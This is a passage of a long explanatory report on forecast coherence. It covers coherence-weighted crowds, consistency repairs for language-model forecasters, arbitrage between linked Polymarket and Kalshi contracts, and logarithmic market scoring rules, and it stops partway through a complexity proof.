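*Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* reports a survey of more than 19,000 people, in which partisans gave their own candidate higher chances of winning a state. Respondents with stronger numerical skills showed less of this bias. They are probably also more coherent, which may partly explain why weighting by coherence works. Even without weighting, the crowd's combined forecasts were more accurate than both the prediction market Intrade and the poll-based site FiveThirtyEight.

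### Trusting coherent people more

Weighting by coherence appeals to platforms because it needs no track record, only a forecaster's answers to two or more linked questions. Karvetski and colleagues developed the approach in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013). *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) compared the main versions on data from six earlier experiments.

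In two of the experiments, 58 psychology students judged statements on 60 topics. For one topic, they gave probabilities that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Suppose a student answers 70% for Armstrong, 20% for Aldrin and 70% for "either". The first two should add up to the third but exceed it by 20 points. The nearest repair changes each number by 6.7 points, and the student's incoherence ι, the square root of the summed squared changes, is 0.115. One formula then sets the student's weight at

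ω = e^(−βι),

where β determines how heavily to penalize incoherence. A perfectly coherent student has a weight of 1. This student's weight is 0.89 if β is 1, 0.32 if β is 10, and about 0.00001 if β is 100. The other two formulas compare people with one another, either by how far each is from the least coherent person in the group or by their rank.

Collins and colleagues repaired everyone's answers before weighting them, so any further gain had to come from the weights. Weighting improved accuracy on the general-knowledge questions and in the other four experiments, in which 2,858 people estimated probabilities from statistical information. The most extreme weights sometimes reduced accuracy, presumably because they discard nearly everyone's knowledge in favour of a few consistent answers.

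Two of their other findings limit how a forecasting platform could use coherence weighting. Weighting helped less when the question format made coherence easy. Half of the students saw the four statements on a topic one after another, and someone who knows nothing about the moon landings can still make four adjacent numbers add up. A platform that puts linked questions on one page may therefore get more coherent answers but learn less from their coherence. Coherence on one task was also a poor predictor of a person's accuracy on another. Fan and colleagues had similarly found in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019) that weighting helped less on questions unrelated to those used to set the weights. So a good coherence score on election questions may not be a reason to trust someone's forecasts about AI.

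Some earlier studies had found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues reply that those studies were too small to detect one and scored the two differently, letting opposite errors cancel in the coherence scores but not in the accuracy scores.

### Tests on AI forecasters

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* introduces ArbitrageForecaster, which tries to repair a model's forecasts automatically. It takes a question, writes a logically related one such as the negation, and asks the model for a forecast of each. It then treats the forecasts as prices, finds the coherent forecasts that a trader would move them to, and returns the one for the original question. The paper's experiments used GPT-4o-mini and nested the procedure up to four levels deep, so that each forecast going into a repair was itself the result of repairs. With negation, answering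 one question at four levels takes up to 16 forecasts.

One round doesn't always remove the inconsistency. If the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, one round moves the first two forecasts to about 55% and 65%, still ten points apart. Nesting more rounds made the forecasts steadily more consistent on the rule behind the repair, most of all for negation, but accuracy didn't reliably improve, and neither did consistency on other rules.

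This result is consistent with the dominance theorem, whose guarantee covers the total score on all the questions in a group. The ArbitrageForecaster keeps only the answer to one of them, and a repair can improve the total while making that answer worse, as the pair at 60% and 60% shows.

*The best forecasters agree with themselves* (2026), from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, reports better results with a looser kind of repair. It compares nine AI agents on 1,430 yes-or-no questions. The company already knew the outcomes, but the agents used a copy of the web frozen before each one. A language model then looked for inconsistencies among each agent's forecasts and revised the forecasts in date order, so that later questions couldn't influence earlier ones.

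Most of these inconsistencies don't violate the laws of probability. In the company's example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts are coherent because Austria is one of those countries and 7% is below 8%. But they imply an absurd 87.5% chance that Russia invades Austria if it invades any of them. A sensible repair raises the 8% slightly and lowers the 7% a lot. A linear program would leave both forecasts unchanged unless someone added an assumption about how likely Austria is to be the target.

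FutureSearch measures an agent's inconsistency by how many percentage points the repair moves its forecasts, averaged over all the questions. The average ranged from 0.96 points for the agent built on Claude Opus 5, the most accurate of the nine, to 2.04 for the one built on Claude Sonnet 5, the least accurate. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The repair improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, by between 0.0003 (Opus 5) and 0.0031 (Sonnet 5), and four of the improvements were statistically significant.

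A gain of 0.003 is about what a forecaster would get from removing a 5.5-point error from every forecast, and it equals the gap between second and fourth place in the company's rankings. Repairing each person's forecasts in the older tests produced much larger gains, from 0.021 to 0.061. The people in those tests contradicted themselves far more, and most of their questions were logical combinations of other questions.

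The correlation is harder to interpret. The model that makes the repairs uses its own knowledge to decide that Austria is an unlikely target, so the number of points it moves partly measures how far its judgments differ from the agent's. If that model is a good forecaster, agents with similar judgments will tend to be accurate, whether or not they are more consistent. The gains could also come from reviewing each forecast again. FutureSearch could test this by having the same model review every forecast without seeing the related questions, then comparing the gains. The sample is also small, with nine agents, several of which share an underlying model, and the company has a commercial interest in a measure that would let it rank forecasters before any question resolves.

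### Which of three forecasts should move?

The hardest repairs involve a conditional forecast. Suppose a platform forecasts a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, a 57% chance of a year of 30% world economic growth by 2055 if that AI arrives, and a 3% chance of such growth overall. These numbers are illustrative, though the 57% matches the Metaculus crowd's forecast and the 3% is close to the superforecasters'. The first two forecasts imply at least a 28.5% chance of such growth (0.5 × 0.57), so the third is far too low to be consistent with them.

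Changing one forecast is enough to make the set coherent. Growth can rise to 28.5%, the conditional forecast can fall to 6% (3/50), or the AI forecast can fall to about 5% (3/57). The table adds two repairs that move all three numbers. The last four columns give the total Brier score in each possible world, counting the conditional forecast only if the AI arrives:

| | AI | Growth if AI | Growth | AI and growth | AI only | Growth only | Neither |
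|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 50% | 57% | 3% | 1.38 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Raise growth | 50% | 57% | 28.5% | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Lower the conditional | 50% | 6% | 3% | 2.07 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Lower AI | 5.26% | 57% | 3% | 2.02 | 1.22 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Nearest coherent set | 41% | 50% | 21% | 1.22 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| A set that always beats the stated one | 42% | 42% | 18% | 1.35 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.21 |

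Every repaired row satisfies the law of total probability, so the law gives no reason to prefer one repair over another. Making any single repair means betting that a particular crowd is wrong, and each one scores worse than the stated forecasts in at least one possible outcome. Raising the growth forecast scores worse if the growth never comes, and lowering the conditional forecast scores worse if the AI and the growth both arrive.

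Even the nearest coherent set can do worse than the stated forecasts. If the AI arrives without the growth, its penalty is 0.64 against their 0.58. This can happen because the squared distance always counts a change in the conditional forecast in full, while the penalty counts that forecast only if the AI arrives. Some coherent sets do beat the stated forecasts in every world. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) defines a version of coherence for conditional forecasts based on penalties like these, and shows that it is equivalent to the version based on bets. The set in the last row, with the AI at 42%, the conditional at 42% and the growth at 18%, has a lower penalty than the stated forecasts in all four worlds. Other sets do too, and beating the stated forecasts in every world doesn't make a set the best guess.

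Another problem arises if conditional forecasts can also be adjusted, because the coherent sets of forecasts then no longer form a convex shape, meaning one that contains every point between any two of its points. For example, halfway between the repairs "lower the conditional" and "lower AI", the AI forecast is 27.6%, the conditional is 31.5% and the growth forecast is 3%. The first two numbers imply a growth forecast of at least 8.7%, so the midpoint is incoherent even though both repairs are coherent.

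The geometric proof and the small-groups algorithm both rely on convexity. Collins and colleagues note that the nearest coherent set is provably unique when the rules involve only adding and subtracting, a condition that conditional forecasts don't meet. Suppose the platform holds the 3% fixed and the conditional forecast is 50% instead of 57%. Two coherent sets are then equally near. One puts AI at about 43% and growth given AI at 7%, and the other puts AI at 7% and growth given AI at about 43%. With the conditional at 57%, the nearest set cuts the AI forecast to about 6% and leaves the conditional at 52%. With the conditional slightly below 50%, the nearest set keeps the AI forecast high and sharply cuts the conditional. A change of a few points in one crowd's forecast can therefore reverse the platform's conclusion about when human-level AI will arrive.

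Platforms can avoid this by holding the conditional forecast fixed, which restores convexity, or by weighting the squared changes so that some forecasts move less than others. Either way, the choice largely determines the answer:

| How the repair treats the forecasts | AI | Growth if AI | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 41% | 50% | 21% |
| Weights proportional to crowds of 1,900, 170 and 35 | 50% | 55% | 27% |
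| The growth forecast counts 20 times as much as the others | 15% | 45% | 7% |
| The conditional counts a twentieth as much as the others | 49% | 15% | 7% |
| The conditional stays at 57% | 39% | 57% | 22% |

The crowd sizes in the second row are roughly those behind the real forecasts. Using them as weights almost reproduces the "raise growth" repair, because the forecast on the popular AI question hardly moves. Weighting by crowd size would make sense if each forecaster contributed independent evidence. Hess and Levine show that such weights are exactly right when each expert observes a number of independent trials of an event and reports how often it happened. The most likely coherent probabilities then come from weighting each report by its number of trials. But nobody has observed such trials for human-level AI, and 1,900 people who read the same news don't supply 1,900 independent observations.

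A track record is a better reason for a high weight, and someone who trusts the superforecasters' 3% for that reason might choose the third row. But their records come mostly from questions that resolved within a few years, and on the tournament questions that resolved by mid-2025 they were about as accurate as the experts. Weighting by expertise could favour the conditional forecast or count against it, depending on whether economists made it.

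The platform can't weight people by coherence here, because each crowd answered only one of the three questions. If everyone answered all three, it could, but it would also have less need to repair the forecasts.

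## How large the gaps between linked market prices are, and what trading does to them

A polling platform that repairs its own forecasts has to decide which number to change. In a prediction market, traders can profit from two prices that contradict each other, and their trades move the prices until the profit is gone. Studies of Polymarket and Kalshi from 2025 and 2026 found that these gaps were mostly a few cents wide, on contracts that settle within months. The same trades are much less attractive on contracts about human-level AI or explosive growth, which could take decades to settle.

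### A trade that closes a gap

Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, studied pairs of basketball contracts like the one below. One contract pays $1 if team A wins. The other pays $1 unless team A wins by two points or more. Basketball games can't end in a tie, so at least one of them always pays:

| Result | "A wins" | "A doesn't win by two or more" | Total |
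|---|---|---|---|
| A wins by two or more | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| A wins by one | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| B wins | $0 | $1 | $1 |

When at least one of two contracts must pay $1, anyone who can buy both for less than $1 has a sure profit. Suppose other traders are offering 50 shares of "A wins" at 60 cents and another 100 at 61 cents, and 80 shares of the second contract at 38 cents and another 100 at 39 cents. A trader buys 50 pairs at 98 cents, then 30 more at 99 cents. The next pair would cost $1, so the trader stops, having spent $78.70 to receive at least $80.

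An offer of the second contract at 38 cents is also a bid of 62 cents for "A wins by two or more". Before the trade, the prices therefore implied that A was more likely to win by two or more (62 cents) than to win at all (60 cents). After the trade, both prices were 61 cents. The trader needed no opinion about the game or about which price was wrong. If someone had been offering thousands of shares of "A wins" at 60 cents, that price would have stayed at 60 and only the other would have moved. Arbitrage therefore works like a repair that weights each price by the money behind it, whereas the repairs described earlier weighted forecasts by the number of forecasters or their records.

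According to *Non-Convex Market Makers* (2026), Pennock and Wellman built trading programs in 1996 that enforced the addition rules of probability in a simulated economy, and prices settled at the underlying model's probabilities.

Metaculus has no equivalent of a trader who can keep buying until a gap closes or the money runs out. When its medians for two deadlines contradict each other, a forecaster who enters the nearest coherent probabilities is certain to get a better total Brier score than one who copies the medians. But these are two entries among hundreds, so they hardly move the medians, and the forecaster can't enter them again to move them further.

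### Finding the links

Someone has to notice that two contracts are linked before they can trade on it. Saguillo, Ghafouri, Kiffer and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, searched 10,237 Polymarket markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. That makes about 52 million pairs, so they narrowed the search in steps:

1. A text-embedding model turned each question into a list of numbers, with similar questions getting similar lists. The team used these to sort the markets into seven topics. In a hand check of 100 markets, 92 were in the right one.
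2. They kept only pairs with the same topic and the same end date.
3. A language model read all the outcomes of both markets and listed the combinations that could be true together.

The third step lists the possible worlds that the linear program for coherence needs. Suppose traders in one market bet on which of two parties wins a state, and traders in another bet on which of four ranges the result falls in, two for each party. If the markets were unrelated, eight combinations of outcomes would be possible, but here only four are, so the markets are linked.

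The team tested the language model on 128 single markets in which exactly one outcome can be true, and it correctly recognized this in 101 of them. It did worst on markets with many outcomes, so for the search the team kept each market's four most traded outcomes and grouped the rest together.

Most of the linked candidates were about the US election of November 2024. The 305 markets that ended on election day form 46,360 pairs. The model gave unusable output for about 10% of these and classified 1,576 as linked. A program then kept the 374 pairs in which some outcomes of one market seemed to happen exactly when some outcomes of the other did. The team confirmed only 13 of these by hand. In many of the other 361, the model had treated a weak link, such as the one between winning a swing state and winning the presidency, as an exact one, or had confused the popular vote with the electoral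 college.

This search also couldn't have found some of the most common links. It would never compare "human-level AI by 2035" with "human-level AI by 2040", because they end on different dates. It also looked only for outcomes that always happen together, and human-level AI could arrive by 2040 without arriving by 2035. So the count of 13 covers only one narrow kind of link, and Polymarket surely had many more linked pairs.

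*Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) also covers implications between markets. The study compared 102,275 events across ten platforms, keeping only pairs from different platforms that were in the same category and open at the same time. For each market, it took the 20 others with the most similar texts. A language model discarded the implausible matches and then compared the outcomes in which each remaining contract would pay. These 20 candidates included 99.9% of the links that the study verified, and fewer than 2% of the final matches were false. One person labelled the 2,000 pairs used for these checks. The much lower error rate is probably due to the easier task as well as the better method, since two listings of the same event on different platforms are usually very similar.

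Looser links are harder to check. Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu (2027), in *Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets*, gave a language model batches of up to ten Kalshi contracts on one topic and asked which were related. Over eight monthly catalogues in 2026, the model proposed 5,667 links. One was that if the Senate removed Donald Trump, he would leave office early. The model rated the link between impeachment and removal as weaker, since the Senate might not convict.

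They tested the links by checking whether prices moved together. Over three-hour intervals, the correlation between linked contracts was 0.071 higher than between similar unlinked contracts on the same topic. This modest difference can't show that the logical links are correct, because two contracts can respond to the same news without either implying the other. The method also never compares contracts in different batches.

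### Contracts that only look alike

A trader who wrongly treats two contracts as equivalent can lose the whole stake. Kalshi and Polymarket both list contracts on the highest temperature in New York, but Kalshi uses the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses the one at LaGuardia Airport. The two stations' readings often differ. Gebele and Matthes report that their pipeline and their human checker both missed this mismatch.

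Suppose a trader pays 95 cents in total for a Yes on Kalshi and a No on Polymarket, expecting one of them to pay $1. If the airport passes the threshold and the park doesn't, both contracts lose. If that happens one time in twenty, the five-cent profit disappears on average, unless both contracts also pay often enough to make up for it.

The 2024 presidential contracts had the same problem in a milder form. Polymarket paid when the news networks called the race, and Kalshi paid on the inauguration. Almost everyone who is inaugurated has first been called the winner, so buying Yes for Trump on Polymarket and No on Kalshi was close to safe. Buying No on Polymarket and Yes on Kalshi would have lost both stakes if the networks had called the race for Trump and he had not taken office.

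A platform's rules can also fail to allow for the actual outcome. Saguillo and colleagues mention the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, which had two declared winners, though the market could pay out on only one.

### Forty million dollars, or ninety-five thousand

Saguillo and colleagues estimate that traders extracted $39.6 million from Polymarket through arbitrage in the year they studied. Almost none of it came from linking separate markets:

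| Estimated profit | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $10.6 million | One account traded both Yes and No on the same question, at prices that didn't add up to $1 |
| $29.0 million | One account traded the outcomes of a single market with several outcomes, at prices that didn't add up |
| $95,157 | One account traded across two separate linked markets |

The last row comes from the 13 confirmed pairs, at least one of which never showed a gap of the size the team sought. The paper reports profits on five pairs but lists amounts for only four, which add up to the $95,157. The number of gaps was a poor predictor of profit. One pair, which combined a market on the popular vote with one on whether the popular-vote winner would also win the presidency, had 6,630 recorded opportunities and yielded $18,472. Another had 72 opportunities and yielded $60,237. The typical opportunity between markets was worth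 about $100 at most, because few people were trading at the time.

The larger figures probably overstate arbitrage. The paper groups each account's trades over 950 blockchain blocks, which it puts at about an hour, but at about two seconds per block is closer to half an hour. Someone who buys Yes at 40 cents, sees the price rise to 60, and buys No at 40 twenty minutes later would count as having earned 20 cents from arbitrage, even though they held an ordinary bet that could have lost during those twenty minutes. The paper also estimates prices for unlikely outcomes that traders left out of their bundles, although leaving one out is a risk.

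In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) applied a stricter definition to the same twelve months. They counted only cases where a trader bought a full set of outcomes within ten minutes, or bought positions and swapped them for cash and other contracts within seconds. The total was $291,424, less than a hundredth of the other estimate. They left out trades in Yes and No on the same question because Polymarket runs these as a single order book. When they recorded both sides for a week in May 2026, the two matched exactly except for 20 momentary errors in 308 million messages.

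So arbitrage profits on Polymarket in that year were probably far below $40 million, and the part that came from separate linked markets was small by either count. Small profits could mean that linked prices were nearly coherent, or that the gaps were too small, too risky or too hard to notice to be worth pursuing. Distinguishing these explanations requires data on the offers that traders could have accepted.

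### Sixteen seconds and fifteen shares

Cheng and colleagues recorded such offers in 75 million snapshots of Polymarket's order books for 173 basketball games in February and March 2026. They looked for moments when a pair like the one in the first example cost less than $1.

They found 290 such episodes, all but 11 of them during play and most in the closing minutes, when one basket can decide the game. During games, the average pair was mispriced about 0.18% of the time. The median episode lasted 16 seconds and returned 1.01%, which is what a trader earns by paying 99 cents for a dollar, so the typical gap was one cent.

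In 77% of the episodes, the cheap offers ran out before a trader could spend $100, and an average of about 15 shares was available in those cases. A trader who put up to $100 into every episode would have made $559.59 in a month, or $2,032.75 with no spending limit. The double payout for a one-point win never occurred.

The study took snapshots about four or five seconds apart, so it couldn't detect gaps that opened and closed between them, and there were probably more than 290 gaps. It also assumes that a trader manages to buy both halves of the pair. They are separate orders, and if the price of one moves after the trader has bought the other, the trader is left with an ordinary bet on a basketball game.

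Thousands of people traded contracts with an obvious logical link, and the prices were almost always within a cent of being coherent. This is encouraging for readers who want to use the prices as probabilities. But the conditions were favourable, because the average contract on the winner attracted $1.4 million in trades, the rules left little to dispute, and the contracts settled the same evening, freeing traders' money.

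### One event on two platforms

Gaps between platforms are wider and last longer. Gebele and Matthes found that about 6% of events had a linked contract on another platform. Among the 1,000 most heavily traded links, prices were typically 2% to 4% away from where they should have been, even after allowing for fees and spreads.

Traders exchanged $3.3 billion on Polymarket and over $1 billion on Kalshi in bets on the 2024 presidential election, and neither platform charged a fee. Before election night, the two platforms' prices still differed by about 3 cents on average, and at times by 7, even though trading on the gap offered good returns. Suppose a trader had paid 97 cents on 5 October for a nearly safe pair of contracts, one paying a dollar on Polymarket if Trump won and the other paying a dollar on Kalshi if he lost. If Trump won, the dollar would arrive soon after the networks called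 the race, for a return of about 41% a year. If he lost, it would arrive after the inauguration, for a return of about 11% a year.

Gebele and Matthes attribute the gaps to traders being unable to offset a position on one platform against a position on the other, which ties up their money in both until the markets resolve. They argue that the gaps don't reflect disagreement about the event, since the news was available to everyone. But they also note that Kalshi mainly served Americans while Polymarket operated under different rules, so partly different people traded on each. Those groups could have held different views, and too few people may have traded on both platforms to remove the resulting gaps.

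They simulated a trader who always bought the highest-yielding pair of equivalent contracts, starting in 2022. The trader would have gained 1,219% in 800 days by reinvesting everything 15 times at an average return of about 19%. Gaps that wide tend to occur where few people trade, so a large stake would probably have closed them.

### 435 districts and one House

The contracts in the basketball and election examples constrain each other in pairs. Tan and Xiao (2026), in *Reconciling District Prediction Markets and Seat-Count Buckets in U.S. Midterm Elections*, examined a much larger group on Kalshi, with 435 contracts on who would win each House seat and 12 on ranges for the total number of seats the Democrats would win. They compared the two sets every day from 8 January to 31 August 2026, a total of 236 days.

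The expected number of Democratic seats is the sum of the 435 probabilities, whether or not the races are correlated. Correlation does affect the uncertainty around that number. If the races were independent, upsets in one direction would mostly cancel upsets in the other, and the total would be easy to predict. The seat-count prices implied a much wider spread of outcomes. Tan and Xiao could explain part of that spread with a national swing that affects every race, giving any two districts a correlation of about 0.06.

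The swing alone wasn't enough to make the two sets of prices agree. On 30 July, agreement also required lowering the Democrats' odds in every contested district by about 17%, which turns a 50% chance into 45.5% and a 90% chance into 88.2%. It also required moving the seat-count prices closer together, so that a range four times as likely as another became only about 2.6 times as likely.

The direction of the mismatch changed. Until late March, the typical adjustment raised a 50% district to about 51%, but from 8 May it lowered such a district to about 44%. The model fitted badly during the six weeks in between, and on 36 days the flattening parameter hit the limits Tan and Xiao had set. They suggest that the two groups of contracts responded differently to news such as the April ceasefire with Iran. Stale prices may also explain some of the mismatch, because Tan and Xiao reused the last acceptable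 price for districts with little trading.

None of this implies a sure profit. To guarantee one from the expected number of seats, a trader would need the sum of the district prices to fall outside the range that the seat-count prices allow. Suppose the market gives a 3% chance to fewer than 210 seats and 3% to more than 249. Those two ranges are open-ended, and the others each cover four seats, so the expected total could lie anywhere in a band about 15 seats wide. Every district price could be three points too high without creating a sure profit from this rule. Anyone betting on a smaller mismatch is relying on a model of how districts move together, and would have to trade hundreds of contracts.

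Tan and Xiao don't say which prices were closer to the truth. The November results could help, but a single election gives only one observation of the national swing, so even if one set of prices proved clearly more accurate, that wouldn't settle the question.

### Fees and tied-up money

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) gives Kalshi's trading fee as 0.07 × p × (1 − p) dollars per contract, where p is the price, so the fee on a 50-cent contract is 1.75 cents. In the earlier example of two deadline contracts priced at 45 and 40 cents, spreads reduced the five-cent gap to two cents. Kalshi's fees on the two purchases would total 3.4 cents, so the trade would lose money.

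The other large cost to traders is having money tied up until settlement. Polymarket's rules allow an unusually direct comparison, because some gaps there pay at once and others only at settlement. In a market with three outcomes, A, B and C, "No on A" and "No on B" together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, the same as $1 plus a "Yes on C". Polymarket lets traders swap the pair for that combination immediately. If the two No contracts cost 55 and 60 cents and a Yes on C sells for 20 cents, the trader spends $1.15 and gets $1.20 back within seconds.

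This works when the Yes prices add up to more than $1, as they do here (45 + 40 + 20 = 105 cents). When they add up to less, there is no swap in the other direction, so the trader has to buy every Yes and wait for the result. In sampled hours between 14 April and 19 May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 gaps of the first kind, which traders could cash in at once, and 2,098 of the second. The two kinds had been about equally common before Polymarket introduced the swap, although its trading system changed in other ways too. Of the 624 gaps whose duration the study examined, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes.

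The cost of waiting can be calculated. If a bundle costs c dollars and pays $1 after T years, its yearly return is (1/c)^(1/T) − 1. A trader who could earn a rate r elsewhere, with no more risk, should buy it only if c is below 1/(1 + r)^T. With r at 4%:

| Wait | Yearly return on a sure 3 cents (paying 97) | Smallest gap worth closing | Same, if the platform pays 3% on positions |
|---|---|---|---|
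| 1 month | 44% | 0.3 cents | 0.1 cents |
| 1 year | 3.1% | 3.8 cents | 1.0 cent |
| 5 years | 0.6% | 17.8 cents | 4.7 cents |
| 10 years | 0.3% | 32.4 cents | 9.2 cents |
| 20 years | 0.15% | 54.4 cents | 17.6 cents |

The last column assumes that the trader reinvests the interest in the same bundle. If the platform pays the full 4%, the trader loses no interest by waiting, so any gap large enough to cover fees and risk is worth closing. Kalshi announced in October 2024 that it would pay interest on open positions as well as on cash, and in 2025 Polymarket introduced a 4% yearly reward for holding positions in some of its long-dated markets. Either company could change its rate long before a contract on 2040 settles. According to Gebele and colleagues, Kalshi also returns part of a trader's money early when the trader's positions together are certain to pay at least that much.

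Long waits for settlement also distort single prices. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026), also by Gebele and Matthes, describes market prices as discounted probabilities, with the largest discount expected for near-certain outcomes that take a long time to settle. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) sets out an experiment with the hypothesis that, when positions earn no interest, markets with distant settlement dates will have less trading, wider spreads and less accurate prices than markets that settle soon.

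When a contract takes long enough to pay out, there may be no trading at all. If an optimist is certain that human-level AI will arrive within 20 years, a sceptic is certain that it won't, and both could earn 4% a year elsewhere, each would pay at most 45.6 cents for a contract that pays $1 in 20 years. Their two payments have to add up to $1, so they can't agree on a price. On a contract for the end of 2040, 14 years away, an optimist and a sceptic could trade only if their confidence in their own sides added up to at least 173%. Confidence of 90% on one side and 84% on the other would be just enough. People who bet for fun, or who hope to sell at a better price next year, would still trade, but the price would mostly reflect their views.

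### What this means for contracts on AI and growth

The median event that Gebele and Matthes studied lasted just over a day, and the linked events typically lasted several weeks. Their results and the basketball results provide little evidence about contracts that could stay open for decades, so the rest of this argument relies on arithmetic.

Deadline contracts are the most favourable case. Someone who thinks the price for 2035 is too high relative to 2040 can buy No on 2035 and Yes on 2040. If human-level AI arrives by 2035, the 2040 contract pays when it arrives. Otherwise the 2035 contract pays at the end of that year, so the trader waits nine years at most. If the money could earn 4% a year elsewhere and the platform paid no interest, the 2035 price would have to exceed the 2040 price by about 30 cents before the trade was certain to be worthwhile.

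In practice, the gap would probably stay much smaller than that, because optimists about AI also help keep the two prices in order, even without arbitrage. An optimist who has already decided to bet and sees both contracts will buy the 2040 one if it is cheaper, since it pays in every case where the other does. This costs nothing extra, because the optimist was going to tie up the money anyway.

Links between AI and growth involve a longer wait and more contracts. Take the earlier illustrative forecasts and treat them as prices, ignoring spreads and fees. Human-level AI by 2040 costs 50 cents, a year of 30% growth by 2055 costs 3 cents, and growth if the AI arrives by 2040 costs 57 cents, with stakes refunded if it doesn't. These prices break the law of total probability by at least 25.5 cents, and a trader can exploit that with three purchases:

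| Outcome | No on growth if AI (43 cents) | 0.57 of a No on AI (28.5 cents) | Yes on growth (3 cents) | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and growth | $0 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| AI only | $1 | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| Growth only | $0.43 refund | $0.57 | $1 | $2 |
| Neither | $0.43 refund | $0.57 | $0 | $1 |

The bundle costs 74.5 cents and pays at least $1 whatever happens. If no such AI arrives by 2040, the trader gets the dollar after 14 years, a return of 2.1% a year. If the AI arrives and the growth doesn't, the trader waits until the end of 2055 and earns 1.0% a year. A savings account at 4% beats both. A contradiction this large between real-money prices could therefore last for years even if every trader knew about it.

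Most pairs of AI and growth forecasts don't offer a riskless profit, because they conflict only if one accepts a premise linking AI to growth. If the AI contract trades at 50 cents and the growth contract at 5 cents, someone who holds such a premise can buy the growth contract and expect a large gain, but will lose the stake if the AI arrives and the growth doesn't. The price will therefore move only as far as people who share the premise are willing to risk their money.

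## Market makers that keep linked prices consistent

Traders close a gap between linked prices only when the profit is worth the fees and the wait, so contracts on AI and growth could contradict each other for years. A platform can prevent such gaps by running a combinatorial prediction market, in which one automated market maker quotes a price for every combination of answers. The market maker keeps a single joint distribution, like the four-cell table for AI and growth, and calculates every price from it. If the calculation is exact, the prices are coherent after every trade, whatever the traders believe.

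### The logarithmic rule

Robin Hanson designed the logarithmic market scoring rule, the market maker behind most of this work. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) begins with a rule that rewards a forecaster based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Anyone can then replace the current forecast with their own if they agree to pay the previous forecaster's reward. Each person gains or loses the difference between their own score and their predecessor's. The sponsor pays the difference between the last forecast's score and the first one's, however many people take part.

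The same scheme can run as a market with one contract for each possible world, which pays $1 if that world occurs. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, give the formulas, where q_ω is the number of contracts sold so far on world ω:

C(q) = b log Σ_ω e^(q_ω/b)

p_ω = e^(q_ω/b) / Σ_τ e^(q_τ/b)

A trader whose purchase changes the numbers of contracts sold from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The current price of a contract on world ω is p_ω, and the prices for all the worlds always add up to $1. A contract on growth is a bundle of the contracts on every world in which growth occurs, so its price is the sum of their prices.

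The liquidity parameter, b, sets how much money it takes to move a price. On a single yes-or-no question with b at $100, a trader who raises the price from 50% to 60% pays $22.31 and gets 40.55 contracts. With b at $1,000, the same move costs $223.14. If all n worlds start at the same price, the sponsor can lose at most b log n, which is $138.63 for four worlds with b at $100.

### A bet on growth that leaves the AI price alone

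Suppose the sponsor opens a market on whether human-level AI arrives by 2040 and whether the world economy grows 30% in any year by 2055, with b at $100 and all four combinations of outcomes at 25%. An economist raises the price of growth given AI from 50% to 80%. An AI specialist then raises the price of AI from 50% to 70%.

| | Start | After the economist's trade | Economist's profit | After the AI specialist's trade |
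|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and growth | 25% | 40% | +$47.00 | 56% |
| AI only | 25% | 10% | −$91.63 | 14% |
| Growth only | 25% | 25% | $0 | 15% |
| Neither | 25% | 25% | $0 | 15% |
| **Price of AI** | 50% | 50% | | 70% |
| **Price of growth given AI** | 50% | 80% | | 80% |
| **Price of growth** | 50% | 65% | | 71% |

The economist's profit in each world is b times the logarithm of that world's new price divided by its old price. In effect, they have paid $91.63 for about 139 conditional contracts on growth, with a full refund if the AI doesn't arrive. The price of AI stays at 50%, and the price of growth rises to 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50%, or 65%.

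The AI specialist's trade then raises the growth price from 65% to 71%, although nobody has bet on growth again. Neither the AI specialist nor the economist needs an opinion about the other's field. If the platform ran separate markets, the growth price would stay at 65% until a trader noticed the AI news and judged what it meant for growth.

Hanson proves that under the logarithmic rule, a bet on one event given a second never changes the price of the second, and that no other rule has this property when there are three or more possible worlds. With a market maker built on the Brier score, the economist's trade would unintentionally lower the price of AI from 50% to about 46%.

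Traders can still cause such side effects by placing the wrong kind of bet. Suppose a sceptic pushes the price of growth from 71% down to 20% with an ordinary bet against it. The price of AI then falls from 70% to 54%, and the price of growth given AI falls from 80% to 29%, because the formula treats the bet as evidence against everything that makes growth likely, including AI. A sceptic whose doubts are purely economic can avoid lowering the price of AI by making two conditional bets instead, one on growth with AI and one on growth without it. The rule therefore determines which of three linked forecasts should move, which the law of total probability does not, but anyone who dislikes the result can bet against it.

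### Why exact prices are hard to compute

The sum in the price formula runs over every possible world, and thirty unrelated yes-or-no questions already have about a billion. Chen and colleagues prove that no shortcut is likely to work in general, because exact pricing is #P-hard. This means that it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, which is usually much harder than finding one. The result holds even if traders can bet only on statements of the form "A or B". The proof turns a market into a counting machine:

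1. Take N events and k conditions, each saying that at least one of two things happens. Counting the worlds that meet all k conditions is a known #P-hard problem.
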